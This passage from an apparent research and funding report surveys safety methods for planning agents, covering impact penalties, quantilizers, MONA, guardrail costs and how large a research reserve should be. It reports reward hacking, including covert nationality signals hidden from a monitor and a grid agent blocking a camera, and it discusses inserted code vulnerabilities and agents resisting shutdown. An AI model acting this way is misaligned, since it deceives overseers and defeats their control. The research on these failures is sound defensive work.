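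The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The side-effect score measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward. Turner and colleagues trained an encoder on random play to compress each view of the board into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary goal. They compared this method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

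| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static board | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells, static board | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value, prevented side effects at least as well on some of the static boards, although the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, this agent usually earned nothing. The attainable utility penalty is therefore most useful where the world changes by itself, as in a house or a factory.

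The main comparison used the same few boards for training and testing. In another experiment, every episode used a new board, and agents with the penalty still caused fewer side effects than agents without it. Adding auxiliary goals helped less than Turner and colleagues expected. The penalty worked well at λ = 0.1, made the agent more cautious at 0.5, and stopped it moving altogether at higher values.

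### Setting λ from experience

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is working. They also replace the Q-values, which are expensive to learn, with any set of scores q_j that overseers give to an action. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U − λD, where U is its own score for the action and D = Σ |q_j(s, a) − q_j(s, a₀)| measures the difference from a safe default action a₀. After each action, the program sets

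new λ = λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is a step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one safe action lowers it by 0.015, so nineteen safe actions cancel one harmful one.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n,

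where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/n. It allows an extra 11 percentage points of harm after 100 actions and 1.1 points after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. When writing the most thorough fix, the agent had a 50% chance of being secretly instructed to insert a vulnerability. The most minimal fix served as the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every fix, each seeing only four random files from the project. The last column below shows the result of a simple alternative that accepts the thorough fix at random, just often enough to produce the same rate of vulnerabilities.

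| Setting | Vulnerable fixes accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method hits its targets well, but the overseers' scores added only about one percentage point, or about three problems in 300. These results are good evidence for the rule that adjusts λ but weak evidence that the overseers recognised the vulnerabilities. Random acceptance would require knowing the 55% in advance, but Overman and Bayati's method doesn't. When they raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of harm stayed within about two points of the target. The scores seem to have been more useful in a text adventure game, where a 15% target cut ethical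 violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the reward.

A planner could use this method with scores computed on its imagined futures, such as how near the robot comes to a person. The bound doesn't require those predictions to be accurate, because λ responds to harm that actually happened. For the same reason, somebody has to detect the harm, and the default action must never cause any. Learning from actual harm is acceptable for accidents like broken cups but not for deaths, and Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

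### What a world model makes easier and what it breaks

Turner later came to see maximising an objective as an unnatural frame for alignment, but it describes planners fairly well. A world model also makes the stepwise baseline easy to compute. The planner runs f twice, once with the candidate action followed by waiting and once with waiting throughout, and compares the two futures. If each future is five steps long, penalising every step of a five-step plan takes about ten times as many predictions as the plan itself. Developers can change λ and see the effect on the next plan, whereas each SafeLife agent needed millions of training steps.

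Random auxiliary goals also still work when retraining rotates the latent space, which can break a safety penalty on a single latent coordinate. A goal drawn at random from all directions doesn't refer to anything in particular, so rotating it just produces another random goal. In the SafeLife result, the only auxiliary goal was a number from a learned encoder, which suggests that such goals can work without labels.

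Relative reachability needs more adaptation. Its exact form compares all pairs of states, a calculation Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. An agent whose latent state is a list of 192 numbers will also almost never return to exactly the same state, so developers have to decide how close counts as a return. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states. For a planner like LeWorldModel, these could be 20 saved images, with reachability measured by how close the best plan gets to each. The images then serve as auxiliary goals, which makes the two measures almost the same.

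This would be slow, because searching for 20 goals after each of 300 candidate plans means 6,000 searches, or up to 100 minutes at a second each. Developers would have to train a network to estimate the results instead. A short horizon also distorts the results, because a planner that searches only 25 steps ahead would count damage that takes 200 steps to repair as permanent.

Prediction error is the more serious problem. Doing nothing always has a penalty of exactly 0, because the planner compares it with itself. A harmless action usually has a positive penalty, because the two imagined futures contain different errors and absolute differences don't cancel out. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and bell-shaped, with standard deviation σ, the average penalty for a harmless step is about 1.13σ. Suppose that breaking the vase truly changes the auxiliary values by 0.5:

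| Error σ | D, two steps through the vase | D, four steps around it | λ needed for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Above 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.45 | Above about 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | No value works |

In the last row the detour has the larger penalty, so raising λ pushes the robot towards the vase or stops it from moving at all. Real errors should do less damage, since both futures start from the same state and will share some errors. Developers could also subtract the typical penalty for a harmless movement. But the whole method depends on how large these errors are in a learned world model, which nobody seems to have measured.

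A model can also fail to predict real harm. If no vase broke in the training recordings, the planner may predict that the vase survives, and D is then close to 0. The recordings may also not show the robot standing still for long, which is the baseline. Longer predictions would count more delayed damage, but they are less reliable, which limits any guardrail built on them.

### Picking at random from the best plans

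Quantilizers don't require an estimate of harm, because they limit how far an agent departs from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed them in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The most profitable strategy might well cause a crash.

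A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as recordings of what people do, and picks at random from the best fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any kind of harm that can't be negative, this gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

Nobody has to say what the harm is. *when to use quantilization* adds that quantilizers give the best guaranteed performance if whatever the objective leaves out can only make things worse. If one trusted plan in 10,000 injures somebody, the limits are:

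| Fraction q | Greatest increase in harm | Greatest chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 10 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | No useful limit |

The last row also shows that if only one trusted plan in 10,000 solves a problem, a quantilizer selective enough to find it reliably has lost its protection. Quantilizers can make an agent much better at ordinary work than the people it learned from, but they are poorly suited to making discoveries.

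Planners already do something similar. The cross-entropy planner described earlier draws 300 action sequences and keeps the best 30. If it stopped there and executed one of the 30 at random, expected harm would be at most ten times that of the distribution it drew from. This limit holds exactly with only 300 samples, and it holds however wrong the world model is, because a bad model only changes which 30 sequences the planner keeps. Executing the single best sequence would raise the limit to 300 times.

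Real planners lose the guarantee because they keep searching after the first batch of action sequences. They draw the next batch from near the best sequences, which soon takes them outside the original distribution. That distribution is usually random movement anyway, which nobody trusts and which rarely gets a block to its target. To get a useful guarantee, developers would have to train a model of how people move, draw plans from it, and search only once.

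Quantilizing planners would also have to execute whole plans. A planner that quantilizes again after each step can multiply the probability of an action by 1/q every time, so the bound weakens to (1/q)^H over H steps. With q at 10%, the bound is 100 for two steps and 100,000 for five.

The worst case can happen. Suppose that at each of five steps the riskiest tenth of trusted actions also scores best, and that an accident follows only if the robot takes one of these actions at all five steps. People who choose independently at each step will do this once in 100,000 runs. A robot that quantilizes each step by choosing from the top-scoring tenth of actions will do it in every run, while one that quantilizes over the top-scoring tenth of whole plans will do it at most once in 10,000 runs.

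A robot that executes whole plans can't adjust to surprises as it could if it replanned after every step, though it could still abandon a plan halfway wherever stopping is safe. Long tasks remain a problem, because a day's work is a series of plans and the bound on harm weakens with each one. If the harm from each action doesn't depend on earlier actions, the bound on total harm stays at 1/q, but the most worrying plans are those in which early steps make later harm possible.

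### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans of exactly that kind. They study multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through several steps that only pay off together. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only

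immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still take the first step of a long plan, provided the overseer understands why it is a good idea. It gains nothing from a first step whose purpose is hidden, because later rewards don't count.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it hadn't seen. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans from its summaries. The designers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its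 summaries, which a monitor missed. It did not learn to do this with MONA.

The third experiment used a gridworld. A camera ended the game when it detected a box falling into a hole, and an agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With good approval scores, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it still succeeded without cheating at some horizon lengths.

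Developers can apply this idea more cleanly to planners, because they set a planner's horizon directly. A pure search has none of the long-range habits that a trained network may have even when its training didn't reward them. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that optimises over M steps and adds an approval score at the end. A planner with a critic has the same structure, so developers could build this version by training the critic on people's judgements instead of on outcomes. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* came close, because it planned only one action ahead and people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages.

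But approval must not come from imagined outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what a frozen copy of the model would decide after reading the summary, the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality. They rank sources of approval by safety, and simulating the AI's own later actions comes near the bottom because it creates incentives much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Planners work by simulating their own later actions, so to get the safety benefit, developers have to give up most of the foresight that made a planner attractive, which a competitor may not do.

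MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A planner would search for any single action whose approval score is too high, including one that misleads the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, but they think it may become necessary once people can no longer detect or correct reward hacking, and sooner in special cases, such as when even rare disguised failures of a safety property are unacceptable.

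### Verdicts

Funding should go first to measuring how much an impact measure wrongly penalises harmless actions when it relies on a learned world model. A student could train small planners of varying accuracy in a room with a fragile object, then compare the penalty for breaking the object with the penalty for walking past it. If the two overlap even in the best models, attainable utility preservation won't be usable until world models improve, and quantilizers become more attractive because their bound doesn't depend on prediction. The lead times below are rough estimates.

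| Method | What a planner could use now | What must be rebuilt | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The tests for interference and offsetting | Reachability, over representative learned states | Two to four years | Keep the tests and drop the exact formula |
| Attainable utility preservation | Random goals over the latent state, with waiting as the baseline | Fast value estimates and a correction for prediction error | One to three years | Develop now |
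| Calibrated conservatism | The rule for adjusting λ | A detector of real harm and a default action that is always safe | Months | Test on planners now, and leave the rest to language-model budgets |
| Quantilizers | A random choice among the best sampled plans | A trusted distribution of whole plans, and a bound for long tasks | Months for short tasks, five years or more for long ones | Test now on short tasks, and keep the theory alive at low cost |
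| MONA | A short horizon with approval at the end | A critic trained on human judgement without imagined outcomes | One to two years | Leave to language-model budgets, apart from one test on a planner |

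## Cost design, test systems and trained people

Off-switch terms, impact penalties and approval scores all end up in a planner's cost function, so a funder might do better to pay for designing and testing cost functions than for extending classical theory. It could also fund experiments on existing small planners, or salaries for a few researchers who could teach others if planning agents displaced language models.

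### Guardrail costs

LeCun wants to build safety into the objective itself. In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, LeCun gives the planner a task cost T, which scores only the last predicted state, and a guardrail cost G, which scores the states along the way. The planner then minimises

T(z(t+H)) + G(z(t+1)) + … + G(z(t+H)).

In his hierarchical version, every level of planning has its own guardrails, so they would apply to the choice between a taxi and a train as well as to each movement.

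A guardrail of this kind is a penalty, like the one in an impact measure, so the planner will break the rule whenever doing so improves its task score by more than the penalty. Designers can raise the penalty, or they can make the planner discard every plan that breaks the rule. Discarding plans may leave the planner with none, so it then also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping.

LeCun's 2022 proposal puts hard-wired rules in the intrinsic cost module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as examples of what this module would register. Under the proposal, neither training nor "external modifications" can change the module. This conflicts with corrigibility, because operators need to be able to correct mistakes they find in the cost function.

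### Which function to write

Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's examples include hunger, pain and curiosity. If hunger means a low battery, a capable agent has a reason to secure its own electricity in case people decline to recharge it.

LeCun also suggests social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise and disliking their pain. Byrnes tries to turn these into a program. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether somebody nearby is happy or in pain. Developers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost. The robot could then score very well by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, as long as they kept thanking it.

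The ratings network would have to judge scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic would have to judge plans unlike any the robot had tried. The search makes both problems worse because it finds plans that exploit the networks' mistakes, as it would if a language model were the judge. Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what LeCun meant. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might answer Byrnes's objections, but somebody would still have to write the function.

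In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He hopes to learn from the human brain, whose built-in rewards produce compassion at least some of the time. His revised introduction, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), rates reward-function design four stars out of five as a research priority, or five when aimed at alignment.

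The revised introduction also explains why reinforcement learning seems to go well today. Researchers train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to treat shutdown as another obstacle.

More ordinary mistakes are also common. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applies eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and finds flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* says experts typically design rewards by ad hoc trial and error. A small team could probably write a similar checklist for planners' guardrails within a year. Finding a cost function that makes an agent care about people is much harder. Byrnes has worked on that problem full time for years without solving it.

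Research on reward functions would be useful even if planning agents never displaced language models. One commenter on Byrnes's call for a new field points out that language-model developers also use complicated rewards, often with another model interpreting a written specification. The commenter thinks few people study how different rewards would change the result.

### How a small error becomes a large one

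Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose an error in the cost function gives a very low cost to one in every 10,000 plans, and that these plans are disastrous. A planner that samples 300 random plans will find one about 3% of the time. With the same cost function, a planner that samples 100,000 will almost always find one and choose it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

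Their model gives each outcome a true reward between −1 and 1. The agent maximises a substitute for this reward, which the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two benchmarks:

- V₀ is the best average result from behaviour chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. Their example is an untrained robot that falls over and lies there.
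- ε is roughly the result of perfectly optimising an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. More exactly, it is the average result plus half its standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues expect ε to be near zero and V₀ to be well above it.

They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between ε and V₀. To avoid catastrophe, the substitute has to contain at least

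(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about the true reward. For each possible outcome, we can ask how likely a fully informed agent would be to bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. The highest of these chances is p.

With V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the expression in square brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones turn out to be impossible. The theorem doesn't establish which numbers are realistic.

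It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns not to break one vase learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that p may still be tiny, but their argument treats every outcome in a group as equally attainable. If one group were "nobody hurt and nothing broken", a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the bound would fall to about 4 bits. The difficulty would then be defining "hurt" and "broken" for the agent, which is Byrnes's problem again.

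A second, more encouraging theorem shows that even a substitute with very little information can improve on V₀ if the agent stays close enough to harmless default behaviour. Quantilizers rely on the same idea. The theorem shows that some safe amount of optimisation exists for some substitute, but not how to find the amount or the substitute.

Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective while the agent works, since their bound applies only to an objective fixed in advance. LeCun's immutable cost is fixed in advance. A better design would let people edit the guardrails but prevent the agent's own training from changing them. The agent would then have a reason to prevent people's edits, so the design would also need something like Hudson's transformation.

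### Planners that a university can afford

Four systems with public code would suit safety experiments. One is DINO-WM, which LeCun also features in his lecture. It builds its world model on DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder.

| System | How it acts | What it could test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Searches with a small world model trained from scratch | Whether a guardrail survives retraining, and whether the planner blocks a switch | Short horizons and toy tasks |
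| DINO-WM | Searches with a world model on top of a fixed encoder | The effect of prediction errors when the features don't change | The encoder may miss what a guardrail needs |
| V-JEPA 2 | Plans one action ahead on a real robot arm | Guardrails around fragile objects and people's hands | It needs a robot and takes 16 seconds per action |
| Dreamer | Acts through a network trained in imagination | Whether trained habits still respect a guardrail in new situations | It doesn't search when it acts |

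Computing costs much less than the researcher's salary. A graphics processor rents for a few dollars an hour, so training LeWorldModel once should cost about $20 and training fifty versions about $1,000.

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) have already done a useful safety study on LeWorldModel in *JEPA-Shield*, using it to park a simulated car and a tractor with a trailer from images alone. LeWorldModel's latent state has no labelled distances, so they trained one extra network to turn imagined states into physical movements and another to mark the unsafe areas in the current image.

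They then measured the error in the predicted movements on recordings held out of training. For each recording, they took the largest error over the whole plan, after adjusting for scale. With 99 recordings and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, for example, the method takes the 90th smallest of these errors and widens every predicted position by that amount. The planner keeps only the part of a plan that stays clear of obstacles at this width and still lets the vehicle stop safely.

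With this shield, the planner parked the car in 84.4% of attempts, the tractor and trailer in 82.3%, and a vehicle in a photorealistic scene in 99.0%. It broke no constraint in 288 trials. Without the shield, the tractor and trailer parked only 60.4% of the time and broke a constraint 34.4% of the time, so the shield improved both safety and performance on that task. Each task had about 96 trials, so seeing no violations is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3% per task.

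The method's guarantee covers a plan drawn in the same way as the recordings, but a planner compares many plans and keeps the one that looks best, which may be one whose errors make it look better than it is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also assume that obstacles stay still, and they needed labels for the vehicle's true position.

Three of the paper's six authors work at Toyota's North American research division. Carmakers have good reasons to pay for collision guardrails, so a reserve doesn't have to fund them. Companies have much less reason to test whether a planner disables its off switch or exploits whatever judges its plans, so reserve money is better spent on those experiments.

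### When the guardrail predicts in words

Predictive guardrails have a more mixed record on less physical tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails for language-model agents in November. A language model, usually the same one as the agent, served as the world model and predicted the consequences of each action in words. The agents worked with no predictions, with predictions they could ask for and ignore, or with a gate that blocked actions it predicted would be unsafe. These are the results on digital office tasks, on scales from 0 to 100:

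| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional advice | Safety, gate | Tasks completed, no predictions | Tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer on the office tasks. On simulated household tasks it helped only Gemini, whose rate of confirmed safe successes rose from 20% to 33%. The other three agents' rates fell by 0.6 to 7 percentage points. Agents with the gate also used about six times as many tokens as agents without predictions on the office tasks, and about three times as many on the household tasks.

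Zhao and colleagues then checked how accurate the predictions were, using seven models. Overall accuracy was often fairly high even when the models missed many of the risky actions. If 5% of actions are risky, for example, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate. Several models missed many more risks when predicting beyond the next action.

The most informative test replaced the real predictions with bad ones. Irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by a further 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverted predictions brought the safety score to 90.1 and completion down to 13.7. Much of the apparent safety may therefore come from interrupting the agent, which also keeps it from doing its job. Running each action first in a separate copy of the environment, to see its actual effects, gave a safety score of 84.7, no better than the ordinary gate.

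Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) reported in *SafePred* that their predictive guardrail was the safest of those they compared. Zhao and colleagues drew on that design for their gate, so their result is a good reason to ask where such gains come from.

A planner can't misread a prediction the way a language model can, because its search automatically adds the guardrail cost to the total. But it can still fail to predict rare harms several steps ahead. Tests of a guardrail on a planner should also include a run with scrambled predictions and report how many tasks the planner completes. If the planner looks just as safe with scrambled predictions, the predictions aren't responsible for the safety.

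### Keeping a few people fluent

Judging by Arb Research's staffing estimates, at most a few dozen people still work on classical theory. Continuing to employ some of them costs little compared with most AI budgets. The figures below are rough assumptions for the United States and include overheads.

| Arrangement | Assumed cost per year | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| One day a week for a researcher employed elsewhere | $30,000–50,000 | Somebody who keeps up with the field and can return to it |
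| Fellowship for a newcomer | $80,000–150,000 | A new researcher, if somebody experienced has time to supervise |
| Postdoctoral post | $100,000–180,000 | Steady research, usually for two or three years |
| Full-time senior researcher | $150,000–300,000 | New results and supervision |

A permanent academic post costs more at the start than a short grant. An endowment that pays out 4% needs $5 million to provide $200,000 a year. But the post continues when funders' interests change, which matters for work that may have no obvious use for ten years. Short grants can leave people looking for money, as Demski was after he left MIRI.

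How quickly others could retrain depends on what they already know. LeWorldModel appeared in March 2026, and Kim and colleagues had a safety study on it by November. They work in robotics, so they presumably had to learn about one new model rather than a whole field. A good machine-learning engineer could probably start running useful tests within three to six months. Byrnes wrote his introduction to take readers with no background to the open problems. Reading it might take a few weeks, but contributing to those problems would take much longer. Retraining in agent foundations seems more likely to take one to three years with a good supervisor.

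The supply of supervisors limits how quickly the field can grow. Suppose each experienced researcher can train three newcomers a year, and newcomers can't yet teach. With two years' warning, a group of five would grow to 35, and a single researcher's group to seven. If training takes three years, neither group gains anyone in time. Work on tests and cost design can therefore expand after a warning if a few people have stayed in practice, but the theory with the longest lead times will have to rely mostly on people who already understand it.

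Part-time posts seem the best value for most of this group. A language-model researcher who spends one day a week on planners remains useful if planners never displace language models, and may notice signs of displacement sooner than a theorist would. A few senior people still need full-time support, because it is hard to make progress on tiling agents in one day a week.

### Compared with more theory

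| Preparation | Lead time | Main cost | Value if displacement never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical theory | Months for results close to engineering, ten years or more for trust in successors | Salaries of senior researchers | Low to medium, since some questions also apply to language models |
| Cost design | Under a year for checklists, possibly ten years or more for a cost that produces concern for people | Salaries and some experiments | Medium to high, since language models and cars also need rewards |
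| Test systems | Weeks to months per experiment | Mostly salaries, unless the test needs a robot | Medium, since factories and homes may use planners anyway |
| Trained people | Three months to three years, depending on the field | $30,000 to $300,000 per person per year | High for part-timers, lower for full-time theorists |

On these estimates, a funder should pay for tests and checklists before general theory. They are cheap, produce results within a year, and show which theoretical problems cause trouble in a planner. But they don't replace the theory. Kim and colleagues' guardrail is about collisions, and a test of whether a planner prevents its own shutdown depends on questions that corrigibility researchers asked first. The best grants would probably pay a theorist and an engineer to work on the same small planner, so that the theorist stays in the field and the engineer learns enough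 theory to teach others.

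## How large the reserve should be

Paying a theorist and an engineer to study small planners takes money from research on language models, which will probably remain the systems that matter most. How much to take depends mainly on the chance of displacement, the transfer rate and how quickly the returns on extra money diminish. The model below combines these quantities. It is original to this report and only illustrative, and no published study supports its exact form.

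### A model of the split

Let the whole alignment budget be 1, with a share x for the reserve and 1 − x for language-model research. With probability 1 − p language models keep their lead, and only the language-model research counts. With probability p planning agents displace them. The reserve then counts in full and language-model research counts at the transfer rate T, so the useful total is x + T(1 − x). If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of useful work brings the same benefit, and the funder should maximise

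(1 − p) ln(1 − x) + p ln(x + T(1 − x)).

Moving a little more money into the reserve loses (1 − p)/(1 − x) from the first term and adds p(1 − T)/(x + T(1 − x)) to the second. The best split makes the loss equal to the gain, which gives

x = (p − T)/(1 − T), or zero if T is at least p.

If no work on language models transfers to planning agents, the reserve should equal the chance of displacement, so a 20% chance justifies a 20% reserve. At that same chance, the reserve falls to 11% if the transfer rate is 0.1 and to zero if it is 0.2.

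| Chance of displacement | T = 0 | T = 0.05 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 15% | 11% | 6% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 11% | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 21% | 17% | 6% |

The only published number close to T is a guess. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) supposes that 1% to 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI arrived only in 2050. Cook says he spent only five minutes on some of the model's inputs. The low end of his estimate is well below any plausible chance of displacement, and the high end is above the top of the 5% to 25% range, so on this model the reserve could be anything from nothing to about a quarter of the budget.

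Success may also matter more in one world than in the other. If Byrnes is right that language models are fairly decent by default and planners are not, work on planners could change more outcomes. A funder who counts success three times as much after displacement should replace p with 3p/(3p + 1 − p). This raises p from 20% to 43%, and at a transfer rate of 0.2 the reserve rises from nothing to about 29%. Someone who thinks planners would arrive too fast for preparation to help much might use a weight of one third, which lowers p from 20% to 8%.

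### When language-model research can't fill the gap

Adding the two terms in x + T(1 − x) is a strong assumption, because it means that enough language-model research could make up for having no research on planners. This is plausible for evaluations, but much less so for keeping a safety penalty attached to the right feature after retraining, which language-model researchers have little reason to study.

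Suppose instead that a fraction s of the work needed after displacement is specific to planners, that language-model research supplies the rest at full value, and that neither can replace the other. The second term of the model becomes

p[s ln(x) + (1 − s) ln(1 − x)],

and the best reserve is simply p × s. With a 15% chance of displacement and half of the work specific to planners, the reserve is 7.5%. The first version, with a transfer rate of 0.5, would give nothing, although in both cases language-model research does about half the job.

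The second version seems closer to the truth, because transfer varies so much between types of research. If so, opponents of a reserve would have to show that hardly any important problem is specific to planners, not just that the average transfer rate is high.

### How fast returns fall

If we don't know whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort has roughly the same chance of solving it, which is a reason to expect logarithmic returns. In an essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields behave similarly. For example, the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on them has grown exponentially. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted the leading contributors to scientific fields and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but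 square-root returns in young ones.

Square-root returns fall more slowly, so it pays to concentrate on the likelier world. If nothing transfers, the best split then satisfies

x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))².

With p at 20%, the right side is 1/16 and the reserve is about 6%, less than a third of the logarithmic answer. Cook and Corlouer assume that research grows as spending to the power 0.3, which gives a reserve between those two answers.

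| Returns to research | Reserve if T = 0 | Reserve if T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 20% | 11% |
| Spending to the power 0.3 | 12% | 2% |
| Square root | 6% | 0 |

All of these rows assume a 20% chance of displacement and use the first version of the model. Nobody has measured returns in either field, but planner safety is young, which is a reason to take the lower rows seriously. Language-model alignment has grown quickly, and more of its easy gains may already have been made, which favours a larger reserve than the one in the square-root row.

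All three rules can fail when the budget is very small. The Global Priorities Project points out in a post that if a task includes a known amount of routine work, spending less than that amount achieves nothing. Most tests on planners have such a minimum, since someone has to build the simulator and train the world models before learning anything about corrigibility. A small reserve should therefore pay for a few complete projects instead of giving a little to every classical topic.

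### Which work has to start before a sign

Only planner research that takes longer than the warning time has to start before there are signs that planning agents are displacing language models, and very slow research may finish too late anyway. Under the model so far, however, a funder has to buy all planner research today.

Suppose displacement happens within ten years and a recognisable sign comes two years ahead. No sign has appeared yet, so dangerous planners would arrive between two and ten years from now. If all dates in that range are equally likely, we can calculate the chance that a project started today finishes in time. The last column applies this to the second version of the model, in which displacement has a 15% chance and half of the work is specific to planners. Each row assumes that all of that work has the same lead time.

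| Lead time | Could it wait for the sign? | Finishes in time if started now | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Yes | Always | 0 |
| 3 years | No | 88% | 7% |
| 5 years | No | 63% | 5% |
| 8 years | No | 25% | 2% |
| 10 years | No | Never | 0 |

The reserve is therefore most useful for work that takes about three to six years. Kosoy's work on wrong models and the larger changes in what a cost function refers to are closer to this range than tiling agents, which will probably take ten years or more and so would be useful mainly if displacement comes after 2036. The rule that estimates a design's remaining life from its age gives about a 4% to 9% chance of displacement between 2036 and 2046. Accounting for the possibility that language models determine how AI turns out before they are displaced would lower this estimate. A chance of this size can justify keeping a few people in the field,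 but not a rapid expansion.

The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar division of labour in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness, is that people who work on a distant problem are likely to work on the wrong part of it, or on something others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. When he wrote, surveyed experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and the later arrival of language models illustrated his point quite well.

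We can add nearsightedness to the first version of the model. The transfer rate T compares language-model research with planner research aimed at the right design. If today's planner research is worth only a fraction n of research aimed at the right design, the effective transfer rate is T/n. With T at 0.05 and n at a half, the effective rate is 0.1, and a 15% chance of displacement still justifies a 6% reserve. With n at Ord's one tenth, the effective rate is 0.5 and the reserve falls to zero. One tenth seems too low for planners, because a reference design exists and researchers can run small versions of it. It may be about right for a proof that depends on details of a system nobody has built.

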